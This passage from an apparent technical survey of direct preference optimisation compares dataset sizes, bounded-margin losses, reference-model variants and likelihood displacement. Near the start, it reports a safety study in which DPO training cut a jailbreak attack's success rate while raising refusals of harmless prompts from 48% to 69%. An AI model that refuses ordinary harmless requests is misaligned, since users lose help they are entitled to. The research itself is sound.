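DPO did almost nothing with 100 or 200 pairs, and Flow did better than DPO up to 500 filtered pairs. With more pairs, DPO overtook Flow, which hardly improved beyond 200. The two fixed-direction methods stayed between 34% and 35.3% at every size. Training on 2,000 filtered pairs worked about as well as training on 40,000 unfiltered ones, which left 12.2%, so the quality of the pairs mattered at least as much as their number.

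The model with the 0.3% attack success rate also refused 69% of harmless prompts, up from 48% before training. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, training on the same 5,406 pairs cut the attack's success rate from 30% to zero without increasing refusals of harmless prompts.

The weak results at 100 and 200 pairs do not look like overfitting. Guan and colleagues made two passes through the data in batches of 256, so a run on 100 pairs updated the parameters only about twice. They point out that larger sets also got more updates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having more pairs. Ten or twenty passes through 100 pairs might have improved the results or caused overfitting.

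### Experiments in which small sets were enough

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, found that DPO and three related methods worked better with smaller training sets, and best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. They applied each method to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had supervised fine-tuning on conversations. The training sets were different amounts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 63,000 pairs of responses from various language models.

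The study covers 13 benchmarks but compares dataset sizes on only one, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions from 0 to 10. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that a little preference data was enough because supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model most of what it needed. They made one pass through the data in batches of eight, so 1,000 pairs meant 125 updates and the full set nearly 7,900. The larger runs may therefore have moved the model too far from its starting point, in which case the extra pairs themselves were harmless.

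In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) trained another Mistral model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of three datasets, separately and combined, with three random seeds each. They measured improvement as the percentage of MT-Bench questions on which the trained model beat the original minus the percentage on which it lost.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Smallest share (20%) | Best improvement | Average improvement |
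|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 1,210 | 7.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Questions and answers | 10,320 | 2,064 | 8.5 points | 3.9 points |
| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 10,176 | 8.3 points | 7.6 points |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 13,450 | 19.1 points | 15.4 points |

The conversation dataset came close to UltraFeedback's best result with about an eighth of the pairs. More data generally helped, but not steadily. On the combined dataset, the average improvement dipped at 60% of the data and then recovered, and one of the three runs diverged from the other two. Bernardelle and Demartini conclude that the choice of pairs matters and recommend work on ways to select them.

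Their smallest set still had about 1,200 pairs. The best evidence for hundreds of pairs comes from the baseline runs in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary DPO on Llama 2 7B reached an implicit-reward accuracy of 94% on new pairs after training on either 364 general-knowledge pairs or 502 pairs about AI. It reached only 55%, barely better than guessing, after training on 2,178 pairs of mathematical answers. With a Mistral model, the figures were 99%, 97% and 52% respectively.

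### What may explain the different results

One difference between the studies is how much training the model received. The table gives the approximate number of updates, calculated from each study's batch size and passes through the data. Learning rates also differed, so the counts are only a rough guide.

| Study | Pairs | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 100 | 2 | Almost no change |
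| Guan and colleagues | 5,406, filtered | About 43 | Attack success fell from 35% to 0.3% |
| Feng and Yang | 325 | 41 per pass | No gain |
| Le and colleagues | 364 | About 137 | 94% accuracy on new pairs |
| Le and colleagues | 2,178 | About 817 | 55% accuracy on new pairs |
| Saeidi and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 | 125 to 1,250 | Best scores on MT-Bench |

The number of updates can explain why training on 100 pairs had no effect in the safety study, but not why training on 2,178 mathematical pairs had so little. The breadth and difficulty of the behaviour probably matter more there. In one general-knowledge pair, the prompt asks for the three primary colours. The rejected answer is "Red, Yellow, and Green", and the preferred one is correct and much longer. In one mathematical pair, both responses simplify the same expression step by step, and their results differ in a single coefficient.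 A few hundred examples may be enough for a model to learn to prefer fuller answers, but to spot a wrong coefficient, it has to check the algebra. Refusing harmful requests is also a fairly narrow behaviour, which may be why some 5,000 clear pairs were enough.

The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. Gupta and colleagues applied the same DPO set-up to two versions of their detector. One had learned during supervised fine-tuning to write out its reasoning before the label, in the same format as the DPO pairs, and DPO raised its macro-F1 from 0.771 to 0.789. The other had learned to output only the label, and its score fell from 0.781 to 0.699. Saeidi and colleagues also found that DPO did poorly on MT-Bench when they skipped supervised fine-tuning. A small preference dataset can adjust an ability the model already has, but it is poorly suited to teaching a new format or skill.

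Counting pairs can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. Feng and Yang's 325 pairs covered only 65 prompts, and each preferred response appeared in five pairs. In Bernardelle and Demartini's experiment, the combined dataset had only a third more pairs than UltraFeedback alone but gave more than twice the improvement, which suggests that the variety of prompts helped more than their number.

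Finally, some of the differences may be noise. In the polarisation task, training on 330 pairs changed at least 44 of 1,452 classifications, for a net gain of eight correct ones, which chance could easily produce. MT-Bench is also small. If half of 160 comparisons were ties and the rest were coin tosses, the net score of one run would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, not much less than the best improvements on the separate datasets.

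Researchers have not established a general minimum number of pairs for DPO. One number is unlikely to fit every project because results depend so much on the task and the starting model. A learning curve measured on the actual task, using several dataset sizes and several seeds, is more informative than a rule of thumb from a different task.

### Giving the margin a finite target

The most direct remedy for unbounded margins is a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite margin. Azar and colleagues proposed one in 2023, called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Their general objective maximises some increasing function Ψ of the probability p that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, minus the KL penalty. Choosing the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), gives the objective behind RLHF and DPO. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, and they become infinite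 at p = 1. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which can never exceed 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains intuitively that IPO resists over-optimisation because a bounded preference cannot outweigh the KL term as an unbounded reward can.

For stored pairs, this leads to a squared error:

IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )², where h = log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))

The margin is βh, so the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of ½. At β = 0.1, training raises the log-ratio until it has changed by 5 nats, and lowers it if it goes further. If the dataset contained many verdicts on the pair, 70% of them for the first response, the best change would be (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2 nats. IPO therefore changes the policy less than DPO does when opinions are divided, and, unlike DPO, it has a finite optimum when there is only one verdict.

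The drawback of IPO is that it gives every pair the same target, ½. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this is too high when the preference for the chosen response is below about 62% and too low when it is above. A fixed target also leaves many pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues show that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's log-ratio, so at β = 0.1 it cannot correct a pair on which the reference model is wrong by more than 5 nats. IPO also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so both can become much less probable together without affecting the loss, as *Preference as Reward* notes.

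The evidence for IPO is mixed. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a synthetic test by Azar and colleagues, while IPO did not. When Saeidi and colleagues compared the two methods on language models, starting from the fine-tuned model, IPO scored higher than DPO on school mathematics (31.3% against 30.6%) but lower on truthfulness (41.4% against 44.8%). They used β = 0.1 for every method, which may not suit IPO. These scores also don't measure how IPO performs specifically on small datasets.

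Another way to set a finite target is to take it from a reward model, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024 as reward-model distillation. The loss is the squared difference between the policy's margin and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. If that gap is 0.85, the target margin is 0.85, so different pairs can have different targets. This restores some of the regularisation that DPO loses by skipping the reward model, without using reinforcement learning. However, the reward model must be better than the labels alone. One trained on the same few hundred pairs can overfit them too, although the GPT-2 experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that it may be affected less than DPO.

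Ratings can play the same role. Many datasets come from judges who scored each response, and converting those scores into a bare label discards how much better one response was. A large gap is very hard to recover from labels. If two responses differ by 5 units of reward, the worse one wins only about once in 150 comparisons, so with almost any practical number of comparisons, the labels will all favour the better response.

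Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose two main ways to put the ratings back. Let g be the difference between the two ratings. Their first loss, RDPO, subtracts a multiple of g from the margin:

RDPO loss = −log σ( margin − (β/β₁) · g )

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β = β₁ = 0.1 and a rating gap of 2, a pair with a margin of 2 has the same weight as an untrained pair in DPO, so training keeps widening the margins of clear-cut pairs for longer. But this loss still keeps falling however large the margin gets. Viano and colleagues therefore limit the term inside the brackets to a fixed range in their proof, and in their experiments, penalising values outside that range improved the results on two models.

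The second loss, ML-RDPO, adds the distillation term to the ordinary DPO loss:

ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(margin) + (g − margin)² / (2V)

V is the assumed variance of the ratings' errors. This loss does have a minimum, which for g = 1 lies at a margin of about 1.23 when V = 1 and almost exactly 1 when V = 0.01. The loss can also use pairs without ratings, for which only the first term applies.

In theory, ratings should help most when pairs are scarce. In the known guarantees for methods that use only labels, the number of pairs required grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Accurate ratings remove that exponential factor. For RDPO, the recommended weight on the ratings, β/β₁, is DPO's expected error divided by the ratings' error. DPO's error bound is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, so with a tenth of the pairs, the ratings should get ten times the weight.

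Viano and colleagues tested their methods on UltraFeedback with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons and ML-RDPO in two. DPO, IPO and distillation, which use either labels or ratings but not both, did worse in all six. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half the pairs had ratings. Swapping the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs barely affected RDPO at β₁ = 0.1 but quickly made it worse at β₁ = 0.025, which gives the ratings more weight. The main experiments did not vary the number of pairs, so they did not test the predicted advantage on small datasets.

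### Using several reference models

A small dataset can also borrow knowledge from other models. Le and colleagues replace DPO's reference model with a combination of several, a method they call multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO). The loss keeps its form, but π₀ becomes

π̃(y|x) = 1 / ( α₁/π₁(y|x) + α₂/π₂(y|x) + … )

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the reference models and the weights α add up to one. A model gets more weight on a pair if its log-probabilities for the two responses are further apart, which Le and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence.

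This kind of average lies close to its smallest value. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the combined log-probability is about −119.3. A second model that gives the response a low probability can therefore move the reference far from the policy's starting point and make training unstable. To prevent this, the method limits how far the second model's log-probability may differ from the first's. With a limit of 5%, the −120 would become −105.

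On the small datasets, adding Mistral as a second reference for Llama 2 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 97.2% with 364 pairs, from 94.4% to 97.0% with 502 pairs, and from 54.8% to 61.3% on the mathematical pairs. The gain on the mathematical pairs was the largest, but accuracy on them varied by about five points between runs and fell to 45% without the limit. A second reference from the same model family added only two points, so the benefit seems to depend on the second reference adding different knowledge.

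Part of the gain may come from how accuracy is measured. Le and colleagues calculate MRPO's margins relative to the combined reference, so the second model's probabilities affect the accuracy directly, even if the policy has not improved. Having the policy answer questions is a better test. When trained with three reference models on the much larger UltraFeedback dataset, MRPO scored an average of 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO across six benchmarks. Le and colleagues did not run that test on policies trained on the small datasets.

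### Stopping early

Stopping training early enough keeps the margins finite without changing the loss. But pairs reach their ideal margins at different times, and training stops for all of them at once. The ideal margin is 0.85 for a pair on which 70% of people agree, and 2.94 for one on which 95% agree.

Choosing that point is harder with little data. Holding out 50 of 300 pairs for validation removes a sixth of the training set, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 50 pairs has a standard error of 6.5 points. The validation loss is also a poor guide to the quality of generated answers, as the Pythia runs showed. For the same reason, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, consider it too unreliable to use as a criterion. A more direct test is to generate answers to a fixed set of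 new prompts at several checkpoints and judge them, which does not use up any preference pairs.

PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, instead gives less weight to responses whose quality the data leave uncertain. It splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small add-on sets of parameters to limit the computing resources needed. During text generation, it scores each response by the lowest probability any policy gives it, after adjusting the policies to a common scale. A response therefore scores low if only one policy gives it a high probability, perhaps because of a chance label in that policy's subset. PEPO improved on DPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. The trade-off is awkward for very small datasets, since splitting 300 pairs three ways leaves only 100 to train each policy.

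## What does it mean that a model cannot separate two responses by log-probability?

DPO can also underperform when pairs are plentiful, and a common explanation is that the model "cannot separate" the two responses in a pair by log-probability. This can mean three things. The reference model may give both responses nearly the same log-probability. It may give the rejected response a higher log-probability than the preferred one. Or the two responses may be so alike that any parameter change that raises the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A near-tie is hardly an obstacle, though it may sound like the most serious of the three.

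### Near-ties and similar gradients

The weight w in the DPO gradient depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it starts at ½ for every pair. A near-tie in log-probability therefore does not weaken the first update.

What does matter is the difference between the two responses' gradients. Write g⁺ for ∇log π(y⁺|x) and g⁻ for ∇log π(y⁻|x). One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by ηβw(g⁺ − g⁻). To first order, the margin then changes by:

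growth of the margin ≈ η · β² · w · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖²

The last factor is the squared length of the difference, which equals ‖g⁺‖² + ‖g⁻‖² − 2g⁺·g⁻. Suppose the two gradients are equally long. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, the margin grows 100 times more slowly than if they were at right angles, and if they are identical, it does not grow at all. (Overlapping gradients can also make the preferred response itself less probable, which is a separate problem.)

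A very small model illustrates the distinction. Each response y has two features, φ(y), and its log-probability is θ·φ(y) minus a normalising constant. The constant cancels between the two responses, so g⁺ − g⁻ is the difference between their features. The table uses θ = (1, 1), β = 0.1 and η = 1. The log-ratio is the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's.

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | Starting log-ratio | Squared gradient difference | Margin after one step |
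|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, different features | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 18 | 0.09 |
| Wrong order, different features | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | −2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Near-tie, similar features | (3, 0) | (2.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

Both near-ties start with a log-ratio of exactly zero, yet the margin of one grows 900 times as fast as that of the other.

The same contrast occurs in language models. An English answer and an equally probable French one have very different gradients, while two answers that differ only in one digit have similar ones. Every token before the digit has the same context in both answers, so its contributions cancel exactly. After the digit, the same words follow in slightly different contexts, and their contributions largely cancel too, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the digit itself. This may be one reason the model learned so little from DPO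 on the 2,178 mathematical pairs described earlier, in which the two responses could differ by one coefficient.

The formula describes one pair trained alone with plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients, so a dataset containing only near-identical responses would still change the model at a normal pace. But in a mixed dataset, such pairs have little influence on the direction of the update.

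Training on other pairs also changes the margin between two responses, sometimes in the wrong direction. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, and raising it makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. The training data had 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and only five for each of the other two pairings. DPO gave the second response, which is the best, a probability of 21% and the first 47%. With ten comparisons for each pairing, the second response got 48%. The 50 comparisons did not include the second response, but they lowered its probability through the shared parameter.

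### The threshold for correcting a wrong order

If the reference model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the first update is no weaker, but training has further to go. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability c nats higher than the preferred one. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the policy reaches the right order once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). This is because the margin equals β times the sum of the policy's log-ratio and c, and the log-ratio is zero when the policy gives both responses equal probability.

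Meanwhile the weight w shrinks as the margin grows, so the last few nats take the longest. If the squared gradient difference stayed constant and the steps were small, the number of steps needed to reach a margin m would be proportional to m + eᵐ − 1. For β = 0.1 this gives:

| Reference model's error c | Margin needed | Loss threshold | Weight w at the threshold | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
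| 0 nats | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 152 |

Near-ties are the easiest wrongly ranked pairs to correct because they need the smallest change in log-probability. A gap of 50 nats is 2.5 times as wide as one of 20 but takes 18 times as many steps to close. A lower β makes the loss threshold less demanding. At β = 0.01, the loss only has to fall to 0.474 to correct a 50-nat error.

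Chen and colleagues list the loss that Pythia 2.8B reached on each of some Anthropic dialogues, averaged over three runs. In three of these dialogues, the reference model gave the rejected reply a higher log-probability than the preferred one, by less than half a nat. Training cut the loss to 0.16 and 0.19 on two of them and raised it to 0.86 on the third. In one of the two where the loss fell, a user asks whether Austria is a good place for a holiday, and the rejected reply just repeats the question.

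The pair with the largest error in Chen and colleagues' list had a gap of 458 nats. In it, a user says they will check a review site to see whether a VPN service is reliable. The rejected reply is "You're welcome", and the preferred one is a long paragraph of advice. The three hardest pairs ended training with losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.693. These extreme cases were picked as illustrations, but they show how large an error a difference in length can cause. Chen and colleagues also found that the easy pairs were much shorter than the hard ones and had less ambiguous labels.

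### How often training corrects the order

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of open models from 2024 and earlier, and most scored below 60% on the common preference datasets. On the Anthropic test dialogues, every model they measured ranked between 45% and 47% of pairs correctly, or between 49% and 53% when they divided each log-probability by the response's length. DPO made almost no difference there, with Zephyr 7B scoring 46.2% before and 46.5% after. The main exception to these low scores was a synthetic dataset on which several models exceeded 90% with the length correction.

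To find out how much better the models could have done, researchers used a dataset with several human votes per pair of responses and calculated what perfect training on those votes would achieve.

| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
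| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps, which range from 19 to 59 percentage points, probably overstate how badly the training went. The ideal figures are calculated as if the models had been trained on exactly these votes, which may not have been in their training data. The figures are also medians over values of β from 0.01 to 10, and the calculation treats a unanimous vote by four raters as a preference of 99.9%, which is more certainty than four votes justify.

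The Pythia run described earlier avoids the first of these problems because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on the training pairs themselves. DPO still corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs before overfitting began, and ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that. They reproduced the pattern with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds per model, but only on the Anthropic dialogues.

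Later models show the same tendency. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and measured a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on evaluation pairs. Better reference models help only to a limited extent, since even one already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs incorrectly.

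### Does the order matter for the answers?

Low ranking accuracy alone does not prove that DPO produces bad answers. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) treats agreement between a model's ranking and a set of preferences as a quantity to estimate, but not as a complete measure of preference, capability or alignment.

Ranking accuracy is informative while the policy is still close to the reference model, as the Pythia experiments showed. Chen and colleagues also tested this by multiplying the reference model's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. At 0 the reference model drops out of the loss, and at 1 the loss is ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when the factor was 1.25 or more, which gives the reference model a strong influence. They suspect that pushing the margins too far from the reference model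 damages the writing ability acquired in pretraining.

Pairs that are still in the wrong order are therefore a useful warning early in a run. Later, forcing more pairs into the right order may make the answers worse.

### Does a wrong order break the equivalence with RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that wrongly ranked pairs undermine the theory behind DPO. RLHF balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so its ideal policy favours the preferred response only if the difference in reward exceeds βc, where c is the size of the reference model's ranking error in nats. With β = 0.1, an error of 20 nats requires a reward difference of more than 2, which means that over 88% of people prefer the response. An error of 50 nats requires over 99.3%. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have the same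 objective only if the reward difference exceeds βc for every pair in the dataset.

Their proof starts from RLHF's ideal policy and a pair that violates the condition. Moving a little more probability to the preferred response lowers the DPO loss, so RLHF's ideal policy cannot also be DPO's. The calculation is right, but the loss it uses includes only labels that favour the preferred response. With such labels, moving probability to that response always lowers the DPO loss, so the same argument would work for a pair that meets the condition.

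DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the data include the minority's verdicts in their true proportion. Chen and colleagues' formula for perfect training gives the same answer for both, even where that answer leaves the pair in the wrong order. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) also derives identical policies for the two methods when raters disagree, provided β equals RLHF's KL penalty. Yang and colleagues' finding is better described as another consequence of having one label per pair, which lets margins grow without limit. Their condition is still useful because it identifies the pairs that both methods would leave in the wrong order even with perfect data.

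Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. This is nearly the same as the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, because the average reward difference, divided by β, was only 0.2 nats, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference that small would mean that people prefer the better response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the scale that Bradley-Terry assumes.

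They also argue that the shrinking weight w can trap DPO among policies that have improved on the reference model but still rank a pair wrongly. "Trap" is too strong, since w never reaches zero and the push never changes direction. But if closing a gap of 50 nats takes 18 times as many steps as closing one of 20, a training run of ordinary length may well end before the larger gap closes.

### Constrained preference optimisation

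The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring the preferred responses in the dataset. The strength of this term is γ, and the resulting loss is:

CPO loss = −log σ( margin − γ · (1/π₀(y⁺|x) + 1/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Subtracting an offset keeps the weight higher for longer. With an offset of 1.35, w starts at 0.79 instead of 0.5, and at a margin of 2 it is still 0.34 instead of 0.12. Taken literally, the formula gives absurdly large offsets, because one divided by the probability of a 100-token response can easily be 10⁴³, so any practical version has to rescale it. The offset also depends on how improbable the two responses are, regardless of which one the reference model favours, so it strengthens the push on correctly ranked pairs too.

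Yang and colleagues tested CPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct using two benchmarks in which a judge model compares answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard has 500 harder ones. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's win rate was 25.2% against 24.6% for DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, it was 32.6% against 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

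The gap was much wider when they deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained on the remaining pairs, and DPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 15% to 17%, compared with 21% to 23% for CPO. This supports the idea that CPO is less affected than DPO by a bad reference model, although few developers would start from a model trained to imitate rejected answers.

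### Adjusting the reference model's influence for each pair

A more targeted approach is to weaken the reference model's pull only on pairs that it fits badly. Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, proposed an early version. MIPO divides every log-probability by the length of the response, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Let K be the reference model's log-ratio after this division and k the policy's. The loss is:

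MIPO loss = −log σ( β · (k − log(1 + eᴷ)) )

If K is large and positive, log(1 + eᴷ) is almost equal to K, and the loss works like a length-adjusted DPO. If K is very negative, the term is close to zero, and the reference model has almost no effect. The change between the two is gradual. When K is within a few tenths of zero, as differences between per-token averages may well be, the term is roughly 0.69 + K/2, so the reference model's influence is about halved for both good and bad pairs.

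On AlpacaEval, with win rates adjusted for the judge's bias towards long answers, MIPO scored 22.0% and DPO 15.1% on Mistral 7B. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, MIPO scored 34.1% and DPO 25.1%, but the gap narrowed when Llama trained on pairs of its own responses, with MIPO at 43.6% and DPO at 40.3%. On the fifth of pairs that the reference model fitted worst, DPO lowered the average per-token log-ratio and MIPO raised it. However, SimPO, a loss that also adjusts for length but has no reference model, scored 21.4% on Mistral and 44.7% on Llama trained on its own responses. The length adjustment may therefore account for much of MIPO's advantage.

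Yuan and colleagues keep DPO's unadjusted log-probabilities. They point out that DPO reduces the weight on a pair while the model still ranks it in the wrong order, which they call "premature satisfaction". With β = 1, if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 nats higher than the chosen one and training has made up 2 of those nats, the weight has already dropped to 0.12. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), makes a simpler change. It replaces the reference model's log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged.

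At β = 0.1, a pair with an error of 20 nats then starts with a weight of 0.88, which falls to 0.5 at the point where the order becomes correct. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, correcting this error takes 2.9 units of training instead of 8.4, and correcting an error of 50 nats takes 6 instead of 152.

With identical settings, HyPO reached a ranking accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred its answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The gains in the main results are larger, with an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, but they also rely on a better reference model and a fixed extra offset. Without these additions, HyPO kept a little over half of its lead over DPO on the two Llama 3 models.

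Yang and colleagues found the opposite. They tried the same clipping as a baseline, and it won 17.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while CPO won 28.4%. Clipping probably did worse than ordinary DPO in their set-up too, since CPO had led DPO by just half a point on that benchmark, though under an older judge. They also derive a stricter version of CPO, E-CPOC, but did not test it. Its loss is identical to a smoothed form of HyPO. The two groups therefore derived the same formula in different ways, but got conflicting results for its simplest form, clipping.

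*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and reduces the weight of misranked pairs. It multiplies the DPO loss by p^0.05, where p = σ(margin) is the predicted chance that a judge picks the preferred response. At a margin of −3, this lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.69. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 47.5% with DPO to 49.8% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 18.6% to 20.1% on Mistral 7B. A variant that emphasised misranked pairs did worse than DPO, but it used an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05, so it also changed the loss much more.

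FocalPO and HyPO conflict less than they seem to, because they define a misranked pair differently. Liu and colleagues use the margin, which is zero for every pair at the start of training, however the reference model ranks the responses. FocalPO therefore reduces the weight of pairs that training has moved in the wrong direction, such as the VPN service pair, while HyPO increases the weight of pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, even if training is moving them in the right direction.

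A pair that moves backwards may conflict with the rest of the data or have the wrong label, and giving it more weight would then do harm. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for HyPO too. When the reference model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, clipping removes a constraint that would have limited the damage.

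## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

As the first section showed, the DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. This is called likelihood displacement, and it can happen even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair may lose probability. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so other responses must then gain what these two lose.

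Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. Training could end in either of these two places:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Preferred ÷ rejected | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 4 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 80% | 4% | 16% | 20 | 0.182 |
| Outcome B | 20% | 1% | 79% | 20 | 0.182 |

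The loss is the same in both outcomes, but outcome B halves the probability of the preferred response and moves most of the probability to responses that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### How one update can lower both responses

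Whether the preferred response falls depends on the two responses' gradients, g⁺ and g⁻. To first order, the gradient step from the previous section, ηβw(g⁺ − g⁻), changes each response's log-probability by the inner product of the step with that response's gradient:

change for the preferred response ≈ ηβw · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change for the rejected response ≈ ηβw · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

In the first line, ‖g⁺‖² is the effect of pushing the preferred response's probability up, and g⁺·g⁻ is the side effect of pushing the rejected response's probability down. The preferred response therefore becomes less likely when g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived this condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and call the coupling between the two gradients "gradient entanglement".

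The table gives the changes in units of ηβw:

| ‖g⁺‖² | ‖g⁻‖² | g⁺·g⁻ | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap grows in every row, so the loss always falls. In the second row, both responses become less probable, and in the third, both become more probable. The third case can also do harm, for instance when the rejected response is dangerous and training was meant to stop the model from writing it.

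The preferred response becomes less likely only if the rejected response's gradient is longer and the cosine similarity between the two gradients exceeds the preferred gradient's length divided by the rejected gradient's length. In the second row, that ratio is 2/3 and the cosine similarity is 5/6, so the preferred response's probability falls. Similar gradients alone are not enough to cause displacement, because the inner product of two equally long gradients cannot exceed the squared length of either. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response's gradient is often the longer one.

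They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the same dataset of forum-post summaries and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses in held-out pairs. Both log-probabilities tended to rise with Mistral and fall with Llama, so the direction depends on the model as well as the data.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues produced displacement in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt per run. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

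| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes, No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

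Shifting probability to other forms of the same word is harmless when they differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" also made "Yes", the opposite answer, more probable. This happened mostly when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

Other researchers had blamed the drop in the preferred response's probability on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, multi-token responses, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. This experiment shows that none of these is necessary, because the drop occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one example with one-token responses, and also in models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning. Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent it either.

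### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

Training can make the preferred response less likely because of how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector u, its unembedding. The inner product of h and u is the token's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

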